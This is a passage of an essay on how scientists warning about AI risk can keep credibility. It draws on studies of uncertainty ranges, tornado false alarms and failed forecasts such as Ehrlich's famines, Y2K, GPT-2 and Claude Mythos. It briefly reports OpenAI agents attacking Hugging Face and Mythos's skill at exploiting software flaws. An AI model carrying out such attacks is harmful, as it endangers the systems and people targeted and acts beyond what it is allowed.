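| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range did not detectably lower trust in the number or in the people who wrote the report. The verbal caveat clearly lowered trust in the number and slightly lowered trust in the writers. But when van der Bles and colleagues pooled four of their experiments, the range lowered trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the verbal caveat. The range's effect on trust in the source was close to zero.

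The last experiment took place on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of a story about unemployment saw the rate given as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%," or as an estimated 3.9% with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 who answered a short survey, those who saw the range thought the figure less certain but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. In the online experiments, words like "estimated" and "around" had no effect on trust, apparently because people didn't take them as a sign of doubt. An AI scientist who says "an estimated 10% risk" probably hasn't told her audience how rough the estimate is.

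The results held for migration, a subject on which Britons disagree strongly, and people's views on immigration made no difference to how they reacted to the range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same result with COVID-19 figures and 10,519 people. A range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it did not affect trust in the source.

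People can react to a range in opposite ways, which an average can hide. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes earlier studies of environmental risks in which between 25% and 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took it as the opposite. A scientist who gives a range will lose the trust of some listeners but seems likely to gain the trust of more.

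These statistics all describe the present or the past, but AI warnings are forecasts. Stanford University's *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019) describes a study in which Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and colleagues tested sea level forecasts on 1,174 American adults. Some people read only the most likely rise over the next century, about 4 feet. Others also read a worst case of 7 feet, or both that worst case and a best case of 1 foot.

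Giving both ends of the range raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points compared with giving the single figure. Adding only the worst case did not produce the same gain. Trust rose because the message included the more reassuring number, which is evidence against the idea that scientists should stress how bad things could get in order to be heard.

Half of the participants then read a further statement that storm surges could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways." The share with high trust fell to 4.9 points below the level for the single figure. People seem to accept uncertainty as long as it has limits.

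This is difficult for AI scientists because much of their uncertainty is of the second kind, which they can't put limits on. A scientist who says "My best guess is 10%, but it could be as low as 2% or as high as 25%" is giving something like the forecast that raised trust. But many people who worry about AI think the most important thing to say is "Nobody can predict what a machine smarter than us would do", which is more like the storm surge example. Howe suggested that scientists might emphasise the uncertainty they can put limits on, but scientists who leave out the rest overstate their certainty.

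### Being confident and wrong

The strongest experimental evidence that exaggeration damages credibility comes from research on witnesses. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge testimony from witnesses who were confident or unsure about what they had seen. People generally found the confident witness more believable before they learned that the witness had made a mistake.

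The mistake hurt a witness's credibility more if she had been confident about it. In some cases the hesitant witness ended up more credible than the confident one. Tenney and colleagues think people were judging calibration, which is how well a speaker's confidence matches how often she is right. A witness who says "I'm not sure about this part" and gets it wrong has at least shown that she can tell which parts of her testimony are less reliable.

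In the Bayes' rule example, a quiet period likewise hurt the bolder warner far more than the more cautious one. Real listeners don't do the calculation, but their judgments seem to follow the same pattern.

The experiments also show why speakers are tempted to sound certain. Confidence makes them more convincing until someone exposes an error. Jurors in these studies learned about the mistake directly, but most people who hear an AI forecast will never check whether it came true. And if a speaker says that AI will certainly kill everyone but doesn't say when, his listeners can't catch him in an error, so he keeps the benefit of sounding confident for as long as they are willing to wait.

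So speakers risk their credibility most when they exaggerate how soon something will happen, or how certain it is to happen by a given date. Exaggerated severity is harder to disprove. If a speaker says a disaster would kill eight billion people when his evidence supports one million, nobody can show he was wrong until a disaster happens, though other experts can still say he is going beyond the evidence.

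### Does asking for a policy cost trust?

Scientists who warn about AI often also call for measures such as safety audits or a halt to the most advanced research. Many worry that this makes them look like campaigners. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this concern in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). Each person in a national sample of Americans read one of six statements by a climate scientist, ranging from plain information to support for a specific policy.

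The scientist's credibility was equally high for five of the six statements. It was lower only when he called for more nuclear power plants, even though his call for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants was just as specific. None of the statements changed people's trust in climate scientists in general.

People probably minded the particular policy more than the fact that a scientist was recommending one. If so, an AI scientist could ask for a popular measure with little loss of credibility but might lose more by asking for an unpopular one. The study also offers mild reassurance that one scientist's behaviour won't discredit the whole field. But it tested advocacy, not exaggeration, and a single statement is a milder test of credibility than a well-publicised prediction that fails.

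### From vaccines to treaties

Fear-appeal research is hardest to apply to AI when it comes to the remedy. Someone frightened of tetanus can get an injection and be much safer the same day, but signing a petition about superintelligence barely changes the signer's own risk. To expect the petition to help, she has to believe that enough other people will sign, that politicians will respond, and that the resulting law would work, and she may reasonably doubt all of it. The climate experiments are therefore a better guide than the health ones. In them, the gloomy message got people to share things, while a message about winning together got them to act.

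Exaggerating certainty makes this problem worse. "AI will kill everyone by 2030" leaves nothing for the listener to do. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is just as frightening, but it includes a remedy, which is not building it. An AI scientist could make the remedy more believable by describing dangers that governments have reduced, such as damage to the ozone layer. She would have to be as careful with hopeful claims as with frightening ones, because overstating what a petition can achieve would also mislead people.

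Some of the health findings are more encouraging. Fear appeals worked better when they asked for a single action than for a habit, and writing one letter is a single action. They may also work better on unfamiliar dangers. Among the experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled, one by Smart and Fejer (1974) tested frightening messages about marijuana and about a drug that did not exist. The marijuana messages had almost no effect, while the one about the fictional drug had an effect of 1.66 standard deviations, among the largest in the collection. People had no experience of the fictional drug to weigh against the warning, and nobody had to give it up. Most people have no experience of superintelligence either, which may be why newcomers at Soares's Harvard talk changed their views more than the experts did. The fictional drug result also means that a false warning about something unfamiliar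 could be very persuasive.

Powell (1965) compared threats to the listener, to his family and to his nation. Only the threat to the family worked, with an effect of 0.84, compared with −0.52 for the threat to the listener and 0.01 for the threat to the nation. Each comparison had fewer than 30 men, so this could easily be chance, but it fits the success of messages about children in Trippenbach and colleagues' American survey.

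The findings about ranges probably transfer to AI risk better than those about fear, because they concern how people judge a speaker's numbers, whatever the subject. Estimates of AI risk are far vaguer than unemployment figures, but van der Bles and colleagues did test a wide range. In one of their experiments, participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, about the same ratio as between a 2% and a 25% risk of catastrophe. Trust in the number held up when the article gave the central figure along with the range, but fell when it gave only the two ends.

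## False alarms in weather warnings

Most of the health and climate experiments gave people a single message, but the worry about crying wolf concerns how people respond after many warnings. Tornado warnings are the best-measured case. The US National Weather Service issues each one for a particular area and period, and roughly three in four are false alarms.

Forecasters track false alarms with the false alarm ratio, the number of false alarms divided by the number of warnings. If they issue 100 warnings and tornadoes follow 25 of them, the other 75 are false alarms and the ratio is 75%. If another ten tornadoes struck without warning, forecasters would have caught only 25 out of 35, or 71%, but the ratio would still be 75% because it doesn't count missed tornadoes. Both percentages are close to the real American figures. Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence,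 but then they will miss more tornadoes. Scientists who warn about AI face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers.

### Deaths, trust and behaviour

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in the casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They used a regression to control for other factors, such as the strength of the tornado and the length of advance warning. They estimated that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher.

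These are large effects on casualties, the outcome that matters most. But the evidence is indirect, because casualty records don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also be more dangerous in ways that the regression did not account for.

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) used a large regional survey to examine the steps between warning errors and deaths. People's opinions of the warning system's accuracy partly reflected its actual local record. Those who thought the system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted the agency less were less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical warning. This suggests how errors could lead to deaths, but the evidence for the last step is what people said they would do.

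For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone between 2008 and 2010 about what they had actually done during one of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings. The interviews took place within about a month of each event. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. The researchers estimated that a ratio ten points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing.

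These people hardly seemed to have noticed the false alarms. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2, although the official ratio was above 50% in most of the counties. Their ratings did not predict whether they acted. People may respond to false alarms without keeping count of them. Or some other difference between the counties might explain the result, since the ratio was measured by county and there were only 17 counties, from rural Oklahoma to the Bronx. Only 11% of the households in the sample responded, and Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution."

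*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in a larger study, a 2016 survey of more than 4,000 adults in 12 southeastern states. The actual false alarm ratio in respondents' counties averaged about 87%, but they put it at 39% on average, and their guesses were unrelated to the actual ratio. Nor did the actual ratio predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. The margin of error allows for at most about 6% lower odds of acting for each ten-point increase in the ratio, compared with the 18% that Trainor and colleagues estimated.

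Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly *more* likely to have acted, as were people who thought tornado alerts were more accurate. People who gave one of these answers should have been less likely to give the other, but the two were almost unrelated, which suggests that many people didn't understand "false alarm" as the researchers meant it. The finding is therefore weak evidence that false alarms make people more careful.

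Respondents to the same surveys reported much more relief and gratitude when a tornado failed to appear than during the warning, and no more anger. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time, and 44% said it would make them more critical, so some must have agreed with both. As a reason for not acting, 1,341 people chose "I did not believe the storm was a threat" and only 459 chose disbelief in the alert's accuracy.

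### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict comes from mixing up actual and perceived false alarm ratios. Hardly anyone knows the official figure for their county, and people's guesses partly reflect how much they like the forecasters. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local weather providers perceived fewer false alarms, so the link that Ripberger and colleagues found between perceived accuracy and trust could run in both directions. Studies also disagree about how perceived false alarms relate to protective behaviour. Trainor and colleagues found no relation, and Lim and colleagues found a positive one. A 2017 study of Nebraska undergraduates by Jauernic and Van den Broeke, cited by Lim and colleagues, found that those who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

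The studies also measured different responses. People who intend to shelter may not do it, and a person who remembers "taking action" may only have looked for a torch. Lim and colleagues counted collecting supplies as action. In Trainor and colleagues' data, the false alarm ratio was much more strongly related to sheltering than to action in general, so a question that combines the two could hide some of the effect. Sheltering is also what prevents deaths, which may be why Simmons and Sutter found an effect on casualties.

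The official record also counts a false alarm when a tornado touches down just outside the warned area or just after the warning expires, though a resident who watched it go by may think the forecasters got it right. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen as predicted. Another 35% described a warning with no good reason behind it, and a few of them talked about lies. About 7% thought of siren tests or malfunctions. The official ratio is thus a rough measure of what residents experience as false alarms, which makes any real effect harder to detect.

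These studies don't rule out a cry-wolf effect, but nothing in them resembles the complete loss of belief in the fable. In the earlier arithmetic about reach and belief, a missed date cut belief in the exaggerator to a twentieth of belief in a careful speaker. Even on Trainor and colleagues' steeper estimate, a county's false alarm ratio would have to be about 61 points higher to cut the odds of sheltering to a twentieth. Suppose a missed date instead reduced the remaining belief in the exaggerator by 39%. His next warning would score 5 × 0.5 × 0.61 = 1.5, against 1 for the careful speaker, and he would fall behind only after a second missed date, with 0.93. This still assumes that exaggeration multiplies his audience by five, which is generous.

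### Putting a number on the warning

In experiments, researchers can set the number of false alarms themselves, which avoids the problem of differences between counties. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had students play the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 nights, students decided whether to salt the roads for $1,000 or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing (details in LeClerc 2014, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*), so salting was worth the money whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

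LeClerc varied how readily a computerised aid recommended salting. The table shows the results for the four versions, each of which had 18 freezing nights.

| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salting | Nights it advised salting | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights it missed | Average trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% or more | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 |
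| 30% or more | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% or more | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 |

Students trusted the aid more when it gave fewer false alarms, even when it missed 11 of the 18 freezes. They were least likely to follow the aids that gave the most and the fewest false alarms, and they made their worst decisions with the one that gave the most. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to decisions or compliance. Trust was therefore a poor guide to usefulness, so scientists who warn only when they are nearly sure may protect their credibility without making their warnings more useful.

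Students who also saw the probability of freezing each night made better decisions, followed the advice more and trusted the forecasts slightly more. Showing the probability helped more than a small reduction in false alarms did. But the experiment covered only false-alarm ratios between 53% and 68%, so it can't show what happens when nearly every warning is a false alarm.

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) came closer to testing exaggerated certainty. Players faced 100 rounds in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. In one version, paying cost 75 tokens, so it made sense only if the chance of a loss was above 75%. One group saw that chance each round, while another saw only unqualified advice to pay or to take the risk, which the researchers had worked out from the same numbers.

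When paying was the right choice, players who saw the probability paid 88% of the time, compared with 62% for those who got flat advice. False alarms made both groups less likely to heed the next alarm, but the effect was larger with flat advice. Bolton and Katok blame the "false certainty" of flat advice. Players who saw both the advice and the probability paid 82% of the time. A second study found little evidence that explaining how the advice was calculated could replace giving the probability.

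Each group had only 30 students, and flat advice also left players unable to tell a 76% risk from a 99% risk, so lost trust may not explain the whole gap. Flat advice worked better when it told players to do what they would probably have done anyway. But AI scientists usually want people to change course, and in that case the probability was more persuasive. In two experiments described in *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, people also understood the chance of a tornado better, and trusted the warning more, when it included probabilities than when it showed only the boundary of the warned area.

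### How far AI warnings are like tornado warnings

AI warnings differ from tornado warnings, which come often from one trusted agency, give a time and place, and are easy to check. AI warnings are few and mostly long-range, and they come from people who contradict each other.

In some ways AI scientists have more to lose from a false alarm than weather forecasters do. About a quarter of tornado warnings come true, which gives people a reason to keep listening. Nobody would be left to learn from a correct warning of extinction, although smaller incidents, such as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, may also give people some reason to listen. When a tornado warning is false, people spend a short time in the basement and come out relieved. A halt to AI research could cost billions of dollars and last for years, and there might never be a moment when everyone learned that the danger had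 passed, so people might feel resentment instead of relief.

Weather forecasters have little to gain from a false tornado warning, yet some of Trainor and colleagues' respondents accused them of lying. Audiences can think of many more motives for an AI scientist to lie, and rival experts will suggest some. A scientist with a short public record also has fewer successes to set against a failure.

Other differences make false alarms less damaging to AI scientists. Their warnings are easier to forget than a siren, and aren't frequent enough for most people to see them as a long run of failures. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, Brenda Mackie distinguishes single false alarms from repeated ones, and writes that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond to the next warning as before. Listeners can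 also stop believing one AI scientist and turn to another, whereas a town has only one official source of tornado warnings. And while the sky clears after a false tornado warning, AI systems have usually become more capable by the time a predicted deadline passes, so a listener may reasonably treat the failed prediction as a near miss.

A speaker loses much of this protection by exaggerating the date or the certainty. "AI will kill everyone by 2030" is as easy to check as a tornado warning, but the speaker lacks the record of successful warnings that keeps people listening to the weather service. As in the Bayesian example, someone who gave a 10% chance loses much less credibility if nothing happens.

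Volcanoes may be a better comparison, because eruptions are rare and evacuations are expensive. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* reports that people later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière justified, although the feared eruption did not follow. It contrasts this with the lasting criticism of failures to warn at Ontake in Japan in 2014 and Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019. Scientists can therefore lose trust by staying silent too, at least when warning people is their job. The paper adds that people stop complying fastest when they take alerts as yes-or-no predictions, and suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do. An AI scientist could similarly say that the danger has risen since last year, and why, without naming a year for the disaster.

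## Past predictions of catastrophe and what became of them

*Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) reviewed 79 forecasts that named a year for a climate catastrophe, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 forecasts had passed, and all 48 were wrong. About 43% of the 79 forecasts mentioned no uncertainty. Rode and Fischbeck's university, Carnegie Mellon, gives these figures in *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021).

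The 11 forecasts from before 2000 put the catastrophe 22 years ahead on average, and the 68 later ones 21 years ahead. The university's conclusion that the apocalypse is "always about 20 years out" describes only the average. The dates in at least 37 of the later forecasts had passed by 2020, so those forecasters had allowed about 20 years at most, while others looked further ahead.

Forecasts that mentioned uncertainty were less visible online, judging by the number of search results. Scientists mentioned it in 81% of their forecasts and other people in less than half of theirs, so the least qualified forecasters often got the most attention. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than science. The difference in visibility is some evidence that hiding doubt increases reach. But search results are a crude measure, because they include pages that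 mock a forecast as well as pages that support it, and a celebrity's warning gets many results however it is worded.

Fischbeck compares the forecasters to the boy who cried wolf and says that after many failures he might not take the next forecast seriously. That is a reasonable guess about how people react, but the figures show only how often the forecasts failed and how visible they were, not whether anyone's trust in climate science fell.

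### Why nobody sees an extinction forecast succeed

Rode and Fischbeck also write that apocalyptic forecasts "are observed only in their failure." This is literally true of extinction forecasts, and it distorts the record. Imagine 1,000 planets, each with a scientist who correctly says there is a 20% chance of extinction this century. Everyone dies on about 200 of them. On the other 800, critics can truthfully say that no forecast of extinction has ever come true. They could say the same if the real risk had been 1%, or zero. Survivors will never see a successful extinction forecast, however good the forecasters were. Still, years of survival count as evidence against a forecaster who was nearly certain of extinction, as in the earlier example with Bayes' rule.

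A forecasting record with no successes is harder to excuse when the predicted disaster would leave survivors. Prince Charles, now the British king, repeatedly warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" and gave a new date when the old one had passed. Many people would have survived such a collapse and could have confirmed his prediction. Missing 48 times out of 48 is therefore a bad record for forecasts like his, but it would mean much less for forecasts of extinction, which no one would survive to confirm.

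### Paul Ehrlich's famines

The best-known failed forecaster is Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist. His 1968 book *The Population Bomb* opened by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. The programmer Dan Luu quotes more of Ehrlich's predictions from Wikipedia in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Ehrlich wrote that India "couldn't possibly feed two hundred million more people by 1980." In 1970 he said that all important animal life in the sea would be extinct within ten years. In 1971 he said he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000.

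The famine Ehrlich predicted in India did not happen. New crop varieties and farming methods, known as the Green Revolution, raised food production there so much that people ate more on average even as the population doubled over the following decades. In 1967 Ehrlich had called for an end to emergency food aid to India. The journalist Dan Gardner argues that ending it would almost certainly have caused the famine Ehrlich was predicting.

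Ehrlich was right that India's population would grow quickly, but wrong about the consequences. Rode and Fischbeck see the same mistake in climate forecasts. Scientists may correctly predict that the sea will rise, but people can build defences, so the rise need not cause apocalyptic floods.

Ehrlich seems to have meant what he said. In 2015 he said, "My language would be even more apocalyptic today." So the charge of hyperbole can only be that he overstated his certainty. Rode says Ehrlich described his predictions as having "near certainty," which the evidence never justified. His remark about England is easier to forgive, because even money means a 50% chance, and a single prediction at those odds can easily fail.

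The failures did not end his career. In 1990 he shared the Crafoord Prize, one of the top awards in ecology, and published a sequel, *The Population Explosion*. He kept warning about overpopulation into the 2020s and died in 2026. His reputation outside his field suffered more. Ronald Bailey of *Reason* magazine called him an "irrepressible doomster" who had never been right about an imminent catastrophe. Gardner accused him of taking credit for foreseeing AIDS and global warming while rarely admitting his mistakes.

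Nobody seems to have measured whether Ehrlich lowered trust in ecologists as a group. But opponents of unrelated warnings still use his failed predictions. More than half a century after *The Population Bomb*, James Lewis included overpopulation in his list of panics that came before the one about AI. So Ehrlich's mistakes still slightly hurt AI scientists, who had no part in them.

### The year 2000 bug

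Programmers saved computer memory by storing years as two digits, and many systems would read the "00" of 2000 as 1900. People feared that banks, hospitals and power grids would fail. Programmers worked on repairs for more than a decade, governments spent billions, and a United Nations centre tracked each country's progress. The United States and Russia worked together to keep a glitch in their early-warning systems from setting off a nuclear launch. New Year's Day was quiet, and many people decided that the experts had panicked over nothing.

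A warning that computers will fail unless people fix them is still true if people fix them and the computers keep working, so comparing the forecast with the outcome can't settle whether the forecasters were right. Ehrlich could not defend his forecast of famines this way, because he had said it was too late to prevent them.

Prevention doesn't automatically deserve the credit, though. One check is how businesses that did nothing fared. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten remembers expecting serious damage among the roughly half of small businesses that had made no preparations, and being puzzled that there was so little. Another reader suggests that these businesses used standard software, which the makers had already fixed. These are only recollections, but they are consistent with the view that the bug was real and that the wilder predictions of late 1999 exaggerated what was left of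 it.

If an AI scientist's warning leads to a law and no disaster follows, people may call the warning a false alarm too. She could protect herself a little by saying in advance what she expects to happen with the law and without it.

### Have AI scientists already cried wolf?

In December 2024, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem," because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world." The complaint is fair only if the advocates had said those systems would end the world.

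Failed predictions of an AI catastrophe by a particular date are hard to find, at least among prominent scientists. The best-known public statements of 2023 gave no date. Hinton said that year that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call his forecast wrong until 2043. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% runs to 2036, and a decade without catastrophe would not disprove it. Critics can object that such forecasts are hard to disprove, but for the same reason they can't count them as failures.

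Some advocates set the threshold for dangerous models too low. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10²³ calculations, arguing that they might pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model above that threshold for anyone to download, and no catastrophe followed. The proposal was a precaution, but audiences may remember it as a prediction of disaster.

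Predicted dates for the arrival of powerful AI have caused more trouble. The *AI 2027* forecasters have moved their estimates back, and Internet of Bugs, in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, treats this as proof that no evidence can change their minds. But people should change their forecasts when the evidence changes, provided they leave the old ones on record for others to score.

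Internet of Bugs quotes a sentence from the forecasters that is more awkward for them: "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published." Anyone who took the title as a forecast therefore got an earlier date than the forecasters believed, which looks like exaggeration. They have a possible defence, though a title can't explain it. The most likely single year can come well before the midpoint of an estimate. Someone might give 20% to 2027, 15% each to 2028 and 2029, and spread the remaining 50% over later years. She would call 2027 the most likely year while giving even odds that powerful AI would arrive after 2029.

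In December 2026 it is too early to call forecasts for 2027 badly wrong. Marcus says this of short-timeline forecasts generally, but recent progress doesn't favour his view. Luu, for example, describes using AI to build a fast text-search engine with only minutes of human work, and thinks the project would once have cost more than a million dollars.

### GPT-2

Critics who accuse AI companies of raising false alarms often begin with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the company declared it "too dangerous to release." The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), does not contain those words. It says OpenAI was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications," describes the decision as an experiment, and adds that the company was "not sure that it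 is the right decision today." People repeated the alarming part and left out the doubt, as they did with Schneider.

OpenAI worried that GPT-2 could be used for fake news articles, impersonation, automated abuse and spam. It first released a version 8% the size of the full model, followed by larger ones in May and August. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had helped choose the samples. When it released the full model in November, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but expected misuse to become more likely as the text improved.

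Some researchers were angry from the start. In tweets collected by Packt, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of hype and fearmongering, and Mark Riedl pointed out that withholding the model made it seem more impressive and kept others from checking the work.

OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 looks overcautious in hindsight, since little harm seems to have followed once anyone could download it. The broader warning was correct, as AI-written spam, phishing messages and fake articles are now common, though they come from much better models. OpenAI had said that it was unsure about GPT-2 and that such concerns might grow over time, so the episode is a poor example of exaggeration. It does show that someone can state their doubts clearly and still get a reputation for raising a false alarm.

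### Claude Mythos Preview

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus calls GPT-2 the start of a routine: "Scare, hype, release. And repeat." Several people who signed the 2019 GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei, later helped found Anthropic. In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at hacking.

Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that an AI model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was 27 years old. Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe." It gave more than 50 organisations access to the model to find and repair flaws in important software.

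Two months later Anthropic began selling a model with similar abilities to the general public, with added safeguards. Marcus observed that the world had not ended and said the company had "played the media like a fiddle." But Anthropic had already said in its April announcement that it aimed to release such models widely once it had better safeguards. The release therefore doesn't show that the warning was insincere.

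Whether Anthropic had exaggerated the model's skill is a separate question. Rob Wiblin said he was "50/50" on it in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, his reply to critics who found his own video on the subject too alarming. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 tests, most of which measured how well a model can exploit software flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with an error range of 3 to 13 months. Some people had seen no advantage over OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because they looked at results for an earlier version of Mythos and partly because both models got close to full marks on the older tests.

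Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws, but the evidence clearly supported only the claim about exploiting them. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. In curl, which had already been heavily checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and reported four that were not real. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype."

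The predicted harm took longer to appear. In September, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Anyone judging the warning then could have called it a false alarm. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). On 1 December the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two models had just solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

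Anthropic was therefore right that these skills would spread quickly and that attacks would increase, but the attacks differed from those its examples suggested. According to the NCSC, attackers were combining ready-made hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and exploiting familiar weaknesses instead of newly found ones. Uren (2026) had already argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that improvements in freely available models mattered more than the argument over Mythos. People can reasonably disagree about whether the damage so far is "severe." As with the year 2000 bug, nobody knows how much worse it would have been without the summer's repairs.

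### When sceptics are wrong

Sceptics make confident predictions too. Luu checked those of Ed Zitron, a widely cited critic of the AI industry. In November 2024 Zitron said Meta was dying and the big technology companies no longer knew how to grow. The next year revenue rose 22% at Meta, 15% at Google's parent company and 17% at Microsoft. He said someone at Google should be fired for forecasting 500 million users for its Gemini assistant, which later reached 750 million. In 2024 and 2025 he repeatedly said that, for fundamental reasons, language models could not improve further, but they have improved a great deal since.

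Luu had ChatGPT list the predictions and then checked them, so they are not a random sample. One sceptic's errors also don't discredit other sceptics. Optimists did badly too when Luu checked their predictions. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil say that 86% of his predictions came true, while Luu puts the figure for the same predictions at 7%.

Zitron still has a large following despite his failed predictions. Luu read many online discussions of him and found that his defenders often deny he made those predictions, or say he was only early. People who know more about the subject tend to give up on him quickly, and one of Luu's friends could not finish listening to an interview. This evidence is anecdotal, but together with Ehrlich's long career it suggests that confident errors can drive away a speaker's best-informed listeners even if he keeps a large audience. Scientists who want to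 influence policy probably need those well-informed listeners.

### Does a bad record count against a new warning?

People who dismiss AI risk often argue that AI will be fine because earlier generations worried about things like coffee and overpopulation, which turned out fine. Scott Alexander attacks this "coffeepocalypse" argument in an essay on Astral Codex Ten. He argues that one false alarm shows only that false alarms happen, which everyone already knew. He compares the argument to claiming that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

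Alexander says the argument works only if false alarms have been more common than dangers that people ignored for too long, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. Nobody has counted both. He admits that his own side also argues from single examples. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, for instance, likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. That story shows only that experts are sometimes wrong about what is impossible.

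Some of Alexander's readers, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, think the sceptics mean a better argument. One proposes that most threats "drummed up by people who stand to gain" from them come to nothing. Another knows someone who distrusts only experts' long-range predictions, especially of catastrophe. She would say that the disasters Alexander names as correctly predicted, such as the Second World War and AIDS, were not foreseen far enough ahead to count. These rules are more sensible than the one about coffee, but someone would still have to count how many such predictions came true.

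Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* comes closer to a count of past predictions. It goes through a century of fears that technology would destroy civilisation, including fears of bombing, nuclear fallout, overpopulation and pollution, and points out that civilisation is still here. It accepts that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning. People also acted on some of the warnings it covers. Governments in rich countries made industry install better technology, which removed much of the smog and cleaned up the rivers.

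In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Bombers destroyed whole cities in the Second World War, but civilisation survived. Like Ehrlich, Baldwin foresaw something real and overestimated its consequences. If forecasters usually make this mistake, AI scientists may be more reliable about what AI will be able to do than about how much harm it will cause. But a disaster can be smaller than forecast and still be terrible. By Palladium's estimate, the war killed about 7% of Europe's people.

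### Can anyone refute a prediction of doom?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make nearly the opposite complaint, that predictions of AI catastrophe can never be proven wrong. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and say their critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They mainly criticize the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

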